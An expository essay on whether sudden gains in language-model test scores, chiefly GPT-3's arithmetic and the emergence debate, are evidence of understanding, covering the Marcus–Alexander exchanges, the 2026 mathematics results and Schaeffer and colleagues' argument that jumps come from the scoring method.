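# Interpreting staged capability gains in language models as evidence of understanding

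## What is being claimed when a model is said to have reached a stage

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. The trained model can translate, summarise, answer questions and do arithmetic. These skills often seem to appear suddenly, with a larger or later model succeeding at a task that a small one failed. Observers describe this change as reaching a stage, and sometimes add that the newer model understands what the older one did not. Researchers disagree about how much of that description the test results support.

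Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that the 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of three-digit addition problems, while the 175-billion-parameter version solved 80.2%. People infer from such scores that the small model cannot add, that the large one can, and that the ability to add must have appeared somewhere between the two sizes. Models can now solve much harder problems, but people still reason from pairs of scores in much the same way.

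### Models, prompts and tests

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. "Scale" refers to the number of parameters and the amount of text and computation used in training. Models receive text as tokens, units that are often several letters or digits long. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied models including Meta's Llama3-8B, which has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000. It receives "226 – 68 =" as four tokens, so 226 is one symbol rather than three separate digits. A child doing column subtraction can see the digits from the start, but the model has to recover them or subtract without them.

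A prompt is the text a tester gives the model. A test is zero-shot if the prompt contains only an instruction or question, such as "What is 556 plus 497?", and few-shot if solved examples come first. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), a study of addition in Google's small model Gemma-2-2b, used two examples per prompt, as in 15 + 85 = 100, then 65 + 12 = 77, then 43 + 90 = with the answer left blank. Such examples do not change the model's parameters. The 80.2% above is a few-shot score. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether a model learns a task from the examples or merely recognises one from its training.

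A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. For each type of arithmetic problem, the GPT-3 team generated 2,000 random examples and gave credit only when the whole answer was right, a rule called exact match. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate text before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, liken a model with limits on this kind of processing to a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper.

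### Three meanings of "stage"

Most talk of stages compares separate models. OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 separately, so the smaller model did not develop into the larger one. Models within one such family differ mainly in size. Between generations, developers usually change the training text and training method too, so a difference in score has more possible causes and is weaker evidence for any one of them.

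When a single model changes during training, however, one system really does pass from one condition to another. Researchers follow this change by testing checkpoints, copies of the model saved along the way. The best-known example is grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe it as a sudden shift in which a model that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples begins to handle unseen ones well, usually while its internal complexity falls. But Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic develops gradually, with the same kind of mechanism at work from early in training.

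Developmental psychologists use "stage" in a stronger sense, to mean a qualitative change that comes in a fixed order: a child learning to count typically grasps what "one" means, then "two", then "three", and only later sees how counting gives the size of any collection. Someone who applies this sense to language models is predicting that other models will pass through the same levels in the same order, but two scores from two models cannot show any order.

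A step is a sharp rise in a measured score between model sizes, generations or checkpoints. A stage is an interpretation of one or more steps as a qualitative change in a fixed sequence. The term "emergent ability", common in this literature, falls between the two. It refers to an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and whose arrival nobody could have predicted from the smaller models.

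### From a score to understanding

Performance and competence are easy to confuse. Performance is what a model does on a given test under given conditions, while competence is what it could do if the test contained no irrelevant obstacles. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the difference with two students, one who passes by cheating without knowing the material and one who knows it but fails from nerves. Similarly, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), passing one test does not establish that a model has a capacity, and failing one does not rule it out, because prompt format, tokenization, context length and output limits can all affect the result.

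A capability is a model's power to do a kind of task across its normal range of cases, as opposed to getting some cases right. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a formal version. A capability ψ is present in a model M if

E[ m(M; q, p) ] ≥ τ, with q drawn from Q and p drawn from P,

where Q is a distribution of questions, P a distribution of prompts, m the score on a single trial and τ a baseline that the average has to clear by a significant margin. The result must also survive small changes of wording. Much depends on Q, which the formula leaves to whoever applies it. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, few enough for a stored table of answers to pass a test confined to them. No finite table could pass if Q took in sums of every length. People who say that a person "can add" normally have the wider range in mind, while the test behind "the model can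 add" may have covered only the narrow one.

Saying that a model understands is a further claim about how it reaches its answers and what it grasps in doing so. Philosophers give competing accounts of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz, for instance, tie its highest form to a compact internal mechanism that unifies many separate facts.

With these words in place, the argument from the two GPT-3 scores to understanding can be written out:

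1. Scores on a task rise in steps.
2. A step marks the acquisition of a capability.
3. The capability requires a general procedure, meaning one method, such as column addition, that gives the right answer for every input of its kind.
4. Having that procedure is understanding, or is evidence of it.

Each premise can fail separately, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

Whether scores appear to rise in steps can depend on the scoring method and on which models are tested. Exact match gives no credit for an answer with three of four digits right, so steady improvement digit by digit can show up as a sudden rise in the score. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. The GPT-3 family had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so any change across that range looks like one jump. If the underlying improvement is smooth, the argument from stages to understanding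 fails, but this is not evidence against understanding, because a general procedure might develop gradually.

A model's score can jump without the model acquiring a new capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a push on the model's internal state can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. A newer model may score higher because its skill is easier to bring out. Millière and Rathkopf give an especially clear example from reasoning models, where the same model can go from failing a problem to solving it when the tester allows it to write more intermediate text.

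A claim that a model has reached a stage also depends on whether the benchmark measures the capability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers often treat benchmark results as equivalent to general capabilities, even though leaked test items and errors in the answer key distort those results. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds that the vocabulary can mislead, because people who are told that a system can reason assume it also has the related abilities that would come with reasoning in a human.

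Freiesleben's own proposal affects what premise 2 commits anyone to. On the "causal" account of validity, due to the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, a test measures a capability only if the capability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for something as broad as reasoning in a language model. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's older "nomological" account, on which a capability gets its meaning from its relations to other capabilities and tasks. On that account, a model's score on three-digit addition would be good evidence that it can add only if it also succeeded at related tasks, including longer sums. The model would not need to have a particular inner mechanism. But premise 3 is a claim about an inner mechanism, so anyone who wants to defend the whole argument has to address the causal question there. Arithmetic is a fairly good case for doing so because,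 according to Freiesleben, addition is one of the narrow behaviours for which researchers have already identified mechanisms inside models.

The main doubt about premise 3 also comes from those mechanisms. Instead of a general procedure, a model may use a patchwork of heuristics, many narrow rules that together give right answers on familiar inputs. Nikankin and colleagues describe one such rule in Llama3-8B, carried by a single unit of the network that becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range somewhat more probable. On "226 – 68 =", many such rules each add a little weight to 158, and together they make it the output. The team concluded that the models it examined relied on this "bag of heuristics" and used neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* reports a similar result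 for Gemma-2-2b. The researchers picked addition because they expected a model that did well at it to have learned general rules, but they found that this one had not.

Finally, someone could accept that a model has learned a general procedure and still deny that it understands. A pocket calculator follows a correct method for every sum that fits its display, and few people would say that it understands addition. Requiring a model to use the human method would be the opposite mistake. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a general way of adding would be competent at addition even if its method were very different from ours. Whether it would also understand addition can't be determined from scores alone.

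### How much a result should count

Since a rise in scores is compatible with more than one explanation, what matters is how strongly it favours one over another. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | general procedure) ÷ P(observation | patchwork of heuristics)

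A ratio of 1 means that the observation does not help distinguish the two, even if it is impressive. The probabilities in the following table are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

| Observation | If the model has a general procedure | If it has a patchwork | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit scores rise sharply | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 1.3 |
| Correct sums far longer than any in training | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |

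The 0.7 is high because a patchwork of narrow rules does well on three-digit sums. The numbers are small and common, and a larger model has room for more rules. The 0.01 is low because narrow rules fitted to familiar numbers help little with a thirty-digit sum, whereas column addition works at any length.

Multiplying a person's starting odds by each ratio gives their new odds. A sceptic who gives the general procedure a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to 12.5% after the rise in three-digit scores, or to about 91% after correct long sums alone. Someone who began at even odds would move to about 56% on the first result alone, or to nearly 99% on the second. Only the long sums bring the two people close to agreement.

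Failure on the long sums would also be evidence, though weaker. On the same figures, the probability of failure is 0.1 under a general procedure and 0.99 under a patchwork, a ratio of about 10 to 1 in favour of the patchwork. That ratio depends heavily on the test being fair. If an irrelevant obstacle, such as a limit on intermediate text, stops even a model with a sound method half the time, the probability of success under a general procedure drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Success still favours the general procedure by 50 to 1, but failure now favours the patchwork by only about 2 to 1, so an unfair test weakens the negative conclusion far more than the positive one.

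The positive conclusion has its own weak point, the word "unfamiliar". *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 for 12345678 + 87654321, but gave the same answer for 12345678 + 8765432, which is 21111110. The paper's guess is that the first sum appears often on the internet and the second does not. This is only one pair of questions, but it shows how a long sum can be easy. If a patchwork had an even chance of getting such a well-known sum right, the ratio for a correct answer would fall from 90 to 1.8.

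Experimenters can guard against this by controlling which examples the model is trained on. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) describes further training two smaller models on 1,000 additions of one to five digits, then testing them on numbers of up to 30 digits. There are about 8 × 10^59 pairs of 30-digit numbers, so a random pair is almost certainly new to the model. The model must also have no calculator or program to run, since otherwise the tool may be supplying the general procedure.

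A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses someone has specified, and there are possibilities besides a general procedure and a patchwork. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments on small networks trained to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) in which several mechanisms ran at the same time and could interfere with one another. Such a model could have a sound method for adding and still get sums wrong because a cruder method interfered.

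## Successive GPT models read as stages of development

People began to read GPT models as stages of development in 2020, when they could first compare GPT-3 with GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published his tests of it in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay for The Gradient. He typed the opening of a simple story and let the model continue. GPT-2 gave "five trophies" as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table, and 24 cookies as the total for four plates with one cookie on each. It completed "I grew up in Athens" with fluent Greek, but it got only one of five less obvious places right, and gave fluent Creole for someone from Mykonos. Its answers also varied from trial to trial. For the language a man from Delphi most likely spoke, it gave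 Greek the first time, Latin the second and Coptic Arabic the third.

Marcus was arguing against Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told The New Yorker that if a machine like GPT-2 could predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". Marcus thought prediction was only one component of comprehension. Shakespeare's audience was probably a little surprised to hear the subject of the 18th sonnet compared to a summer's day, but still understood him. Marcus saw comprehension as mainly interpretation, which includes keeping track of objects and events as a story goes on.

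The trophy question does little to settle this dispute, because "three" was both the right answer and the most likely next word, so GPT-2 failed at prediction and interpretation together. The sonnet shows that people can understand without predicting perfectly, but this doesn't contradict Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would be enough for understanding. No real model predicts perfectly, so nobody can test that claim directly. Marcus did show that GPT-2 could not reliably keep track of a few objects on a table, and he left a list of questions that anyone could try on the next model.

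### The stages of 2020

GPT-3 appeared a few months later. In July 2020, *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the user orthonormal, compared the two models' writing and found that grammar had come first, then sensible content, then tone, then coherence over longer passages. Causal inference and planning were still missing, but orthonormal thought that larger models of the same design might acquire them in turn without a new breakthrough.

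"Stage" here has the meaning it has in developmental psychology, but the evidence came mostly from two models, which are too few to establish an order. Only the part about causal inference and planning was a real prediction.

Orthonormal later added a correction saying that GPT-3 had memorised one of the poems offered as evidence. A copied poem has the grammar, content, tone and coherence of whoever wrote it, so it can make a model look as if it has passed through all four stages at once. Readers can't tell from the poem alone that it was copied and have to search for the original.

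Even an original poem is weak evidence if somebody picked it, as happened with most of the samples that circulated in 2020. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* (nostalgebraist, 2021) quotes estimates by the writer gwern, who had to read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing, but only about five of GPT-3's. If one in 50 of GPT-2's poems is good, the chance of at least one good poem in 100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. For GPT-3, at one in five, the chance is practically 100%. A good poem picked from 100 therefore favours GPT-3 over GPT-2 by less than 1.2 to 1, whereas one drawn at random would favour it by 10 to 1.

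### Scott Alexander's retests

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on Marcus's questions. His post *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that a new model fails and says that they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Alexander also scored it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. When one of these prompts described a dining table too wide for a doorway, the original had suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw, while the newer version suggested removing the table's legs.

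Alexander therefore expected larger models to avoid most such failures within a year or two. He suspected that Marcus was wrong but did not think the retests proved it. Someone could fix an embarrassing mistake in ELIZA, a keyword-matching chatbot from the 1960s, and a critic could still fairly say that the chatbot had nothing like human intelligence.

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that fixing the examples had not fixed the underlying problem. He and his collaborator, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, had sorted GPT-3's failures into classes such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He said nobody would claim that a newer model had solved any of these classes. He granted that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but attributed this to larger stores of text about how people use words. In his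 view, the models still had no cognitive model of the world.

In the reply, Davis also raises a good objection to the method. Alexander had retested only the questions that the old version got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that had got worse. This matters a great deal when a model's answers vary. For example, if a model has a random 60% chance of answering each question correctly and is retested on six questions it got wrong, it will get four or more right about 54% of the time without having improved. When Davis compared the two versions on the full set of questions, he found a much smaller gain, and some answers had got worse.

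"Size" is doubtful as well. Alexander called the newer version bigger, but Marcus identifies it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback. If Marcus is right, the second retest compared two training methods, and its result is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

The same objection does not hold for GPT-4. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that OpenAI's next major model answered all 15 of the questions in Alexander's post correctly. Under the 60% assumption, a model that had not improved would do this about once in 2,100 tries. But the questions had become famous by then, and one commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on them. Another pointed out that the pages containing the questions mostly gave GPT-3's wrong answers, so merely training on those pages would not obviously help. A third found that GPT-4 did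 just as well on a couple of reworded questions, though that is a very small test.

Marcus's argument has its own weakness. If getting the trophies wrong was evidence that GPT-2 lacked a model of the world, then getting them right must be at least some evidence that GPT-4 had one. Leaked questions are a legitimate reason to discount a success, but they would not explain success on new questions of the same kind. Marcus preferred another test. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4. That bet is almost too safe, because a model that answered 99% of such questions correctly would still get about five wrong in 500, and two determined people can ask 500 questions in a day. A commenter on the 2023 post suggested a more demanding test. If certain classes of problem really stay hard, someone should be able to build a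 benchmark from them on which model after model does badly.

In a second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus objected that he had offered the failures as evidence, not proof. He put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift to reach human-level generality at 90%, against Alexander's 60%, and the chance that symbol manipulation would be a necessary part of it at 80%, against Alexander's 34%. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was simply bigger than GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. By this point the two men were arguing mostly about how to build future systems, and either position was compatible with any view about whether GPT-3 understood anything.

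### Extrapolating from one gain

Nostalgebraist had raised a different objection a year earlier. The case for expecting great things from larger models had four parts:

1. More computation and more text will keep lowering a model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text.
2. The loss might go on falling until only the true randomness of text remains.
3. A model that had captured every pattern in human writing would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
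4. Each affordable reduction in loss makes a model smarter by enough to matter.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three parts and doubted the fourth. An ability that emerges only with the last small reduction in loss could be out of reach for any computer people will ever build. The only support for the fourth part was that GPT-3 seemed meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, and a single gain can't show whether later gains will stay steady, level off or accelerate.

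The size of that one gain was also uncertain, because a larger model may score higher by being better at the task, better at guessing the intended task from the prompt, or both. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, the 175-billion-parameter model did about as well as BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Much of what looked new in GPT-3 may therefore have already been present in far smaller models, but prompting did not bring it out.

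Nostalgebraist also doubted that there were stages. On this account, people expect intelligence to grow as it seems to in children, who fail to understand something at one age and understand it fully a year or two later. Language models instead improve gradually on everything at once, seeming to understand 10% of the time and then 11%. OpenAI had described "phases of learning" in which models of 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" whichever president they were asked for, while models of 3 billion got the order right. Nostalgebraist gave the GPT-2 models a dated list of presidents instead and looked at the probability they assigned to each next name. The smaller models often had the right name among their top ten guesses but not in first place. To someone who looks only at the first guess, a new phase seems to begin when the right name moves from second place to first.

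Improvement was not always gradual. The draft already mentioned GPT-3's arithmetic as a sudden gain, and a later note added early results from BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, in which two tasks improved smoothly and two jumped at around 100 billion parameters. Whether a skill arrives suddenly therefore has to be checked separately for each skill.

The argument was logically sound, because one gain was not enough to extrapolate from. Nostalgebraist's own forecast turned out much worse. Nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, that they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and that little would come of making models larger. By November 2021 nostalgebraist no longer endorsed every claim in the draft. Five years later language models were settling famous open questions in mathematics.

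### The record by the end of 2026

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra (Smithsonian magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, 2026). A few weeks later OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. By September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model had produced results in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. That month an internal OpenAI system also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations for fluid motion. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (2026) compared the result to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov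 at chess.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly a sound judgement could go out of date. Proposed in 1859, it concerns the distribution of prime numbers and says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. In August Anthropic set Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Anthropic described in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (2026) judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week before. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself, TechSpot (2026) reported. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) recounts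 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Maynard may well have been right about the methods he was discussing, but his remark was no guide to what a model would do with other methods three months later.

Timothy Gowers (2026) ran into the same difficulty when he tried to say what kind of mathematics the models were good at. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, he wrote in August that they had solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples rather than proofs, although they could find difficult proofs too. He was wary of basing a theory on this, partly because "counterexample" is hard to define. For example, Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. One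 can restate this as the discovery of a number N beyond which there are no exceptions, which makes N a counterexample to the claim that exceptions go on for ever, but nobody would describe Vinogradov's achievement that way. Gowers expected his account to date quickly, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was soon a major exception to the pattern. While the pattern held, it did not look much like a stage of development, because two problems of similar difficulty could fall on opposite sides of it depending on the kind of answer they needed.

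Forecasters as a group had underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

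Alexander and orthonormal were therefore closer to the truth about capability than nostalgebraist, and it is natural to say that a model is planning when it proves a theorem over many thousands of steps. The evidence is weaker that the two forecasters were right about how models would get there. Orthonormal expected that scaling up the same design would be enough, but developers have since added long training by trial and error, reasoning modes and tools, so the record does not show what size alone would have achieved. Marcus could also point out that the Riemann proof came in a form that a symbolic program checks, an arrangement that at least resembles the hybrid systems he had recommended.

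### A good forecast and a demonstration of understanding

Alexander said that he was only matching patterns. Later models had succeeded on critics' earlier examples of failure, so he expected the same for the new ones. He could make this forecast without any view about how models work, and it could come true whether newer models have general procedures or much larger patchworks of heuristics. Its success is therefore little evidence for either explanation over the other.

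A forecast derived from a theory of what models lack is more informative, at least when it fails. If GPT models have no grasp of objects and events, they should keep failing ordinary questions about trophies and dry cleaning. When they began to answer such questions correctly, the claim that they lack this grasp lost support. Its defenders can still say that the lack remains but now takes a longer or stranger question to expose. Marcus anticipated this in 2022, when he wrote that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 where one had been enough before. Each such revision makes the claim harder to refute and less informative about the model.

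Research mathematics is better evidence than the retests because its answers can be new. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy, which rules out the explanation that undermined orthonormal's poem as evidence. Novelty still needs checking in each case. *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (Smithsonian magazine, 2026) reports that after the Navier–Stokes announcement, people asked whether OpenAI's models could have used data from two mathematicians working on a similar breakthrough. It can also be unclear whose capability a joint result demonstrates. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

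Lean's certificate would be the same if a person had written every line of the proof or a program had found the lines by blind search, so it is no evidence of how Claude reached them. Blind search is very implausible for a proof of this length, however, and the result is strong evidence of a general capability in mathematics. Whether that capability amounts to understanding depends on what one means by understanding.

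### What a level label asserts

Formal scales now give clearer terms than "stage". *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), ranks AI systems by how they compare with people. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A separate axis distinguishes narrow systems from general ones. The scale deliberately measures what a system can do and not how it does it, so a label such as "Expert" gives the system's rank on some range of tasks. The label does not imply that the system understands those tasks, or that it passed through the lower levels, since a chess program, for example, can be superhuman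 in its first public version.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI models against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas drawn from a theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Both models score zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. No child combines that deficit with GPT-5's mathematical ability, so a score of 57% does not mean that GPT-5 is at a stage a little over halfway to adulthood.

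## Jumps in arithmetic scores as models grow

Arithmetic is the standard example of a skill that seems to appear suddenly. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of addition problems that each of six of these models got right when the prompt included solved examples.

| Parameters | Two-digit sums | Three-digit sums |
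|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.2 |

The two-digit addition score rose more than fourfold when the model roughly doubled in size, from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. The three-digit score was close to zero until 13 billion parameters, and most of its rise came after that. Even the largest model scored only 25.5% on four-digit sums and 9.3% on five-digit sums. Subtraction followed much the same pattern. The largest model also solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of short combined problems such as 9 × (7 + 5).

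These figures depend on the prompt. Without solved examples, the largest model's score fell to 76.9% on two-digit sums and 34.2% on three-digit sums. Not every skill improved in a jump. On most of the paper's word-unscrambling tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size.

### Memorised sums and forgotten carries

A model could score well on three-digit sums because it had seen them in training. To check this, Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the sums in their test, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, an error that would give 75 for 47 + 38. They took this to suggest that GPT-3 was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation" rather than looking up answers in a memorised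 table.

The search is good evidence that GPT-3 did not simply copy written-out sums, although it would have missed a sum in any other form, such as a diet plan that lists two amounts of calories and their total. It also could not detect whether GPT-3 was helped by familiarity with the individual numbers. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that arithmetic accuracy is highly correlated with how often the numbers occur in training text, whereas someone using column addition would have no more trouble with rare numbers than with common ones.

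The argument from carrying is weaker. In an online forum discussion of the paper, readers pointed out that a model would also fail to carry if it had memorised only the 100 sums of single digits and applied them column by column. The errors are therefore evidence against a memorised table of three-digit sums, but not against this much smaller table. Another reader replied that GPT-3 got nearly all two-digit sums right, so it must usually have carried correctly.

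A short calculation partly supports that reply. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55% of the time. A method that never carries gets a sum right only if this happens in every column except the leftmost, so it would score 55% on two-digit sums, 30% on three-digit sums, 17% on four and 9% on five. The largest GPT-3 scored far above this on two and three digits and somewhat above it on four. On five digits it scored 9.3%, no better than the method that never carries. Brown and colleagues read the four- and five-digit scores as a sign of "at least some capacity to generalize" to longer numbers, but the five-digit score is weak evidence for that.

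However, one matching score doesn't prove that a model never carries. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on two-digit sums, almost exactly what it would score without carrying, but it scored only 8.4% on three-digit sums, where the same method would give 30%.

Memorising single-digit sums is also compatible with having a general procedure for addition. Children who learn column addition memorise these sums too, then learn a rule for carrying that works in every column. The important question is whether the model has such a rule, and its errors on short sums aren't enough to tell.

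### How Wei and colleagues defined emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that is absent from smaller models and can't be predicted from them. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

Under the definition, an ability must be both absent from smaller models and unpredictable from them, but the first can be true without the second. Smaller models may score zero on a task while some other measurement of them shows that success is approaching. Much of the later dispute is about whether such a measurement exists.

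Wei and colleagues report that on a BIG-bench set of three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. They list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model got only 8.4% of three-digit sums right in Brown and colleagues' test, so "emerging" here means that the score has begun to rise from near zero, not that the model can do the task reliably.

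"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists techniques that help only above a certain model size. Training a model to write out intermediate steps improved eight-digit addition only in models with at least about 40 million parameters. That is less than a thousandth of the size at which GPT-3 began to manage four-digit sums without such help. The size at which addition appears therefore depends heavily on what the tester lets the model do.

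The model size at which scores jump also depends on training. Wei and colleagues warn that better training text can lower this threshold, and later models support this. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how models add, Llama3-8B scored 100% on a set of simple additions and Olmo 2 7B scored 99%. Both are smaller than the GPT-3 model that scored 8.4% on three-digit sums. If adding three-digit numbers is a stage, models do not all reach it at the same size.

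### How smooth improvement produces a steep curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument begins with a model's loss, which usually falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

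L(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, which means that this probability is

p = exp(−L(N)).

To keep the example simple, let each digit be one token. If errors on different digits are independent, all K digits of the answer are right, as exact match requires, with probability

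p^K = exp(−K × L(N)).

If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right is p⁵, which rises steeply when p is high. The chance is about 0.03 when p is 0.5, 0.33 when p is 0.8, 0.59 when p is 0.9, 0.77 when p is 0.95 and 0.95 when p is 0.99. A model that improves from 0.8 to 0.95 on single digits more than doubles its score on whole answers.

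In a hypothetical family of models with c = 256 million and α = −0.5, the loss halves every time the number of parameters quadruples.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance that one digit is right | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 2% |
| 1.6 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% |
| 6.4 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% |
| 25.6 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% |
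| 102.4 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 78% |

The loss follows the same rule at every model size in the table. But a developer who had trained only the models with 0.4 and 25.6 billion parameters would see the score rise from 2% to 61% and might well conclude that the ability to add had appeared somewhere in between.

Small tests make the illusion stronger. The smallest model in the table gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so on a test of 2,000 sums it has roughly an even chance of scoring zero and appearing completely unable to add.

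### What happened when they re-scored GPT-3

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores jumped as the models grew when the answer had four or five digits. The team then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's answer, and the scores improved smoothly. When the team kept exact match but used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

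"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found a similar pattern in BIG-bench. More than 92% of the abilities listed as emergent there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the model ranks the correct option first and no credit otherwise. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

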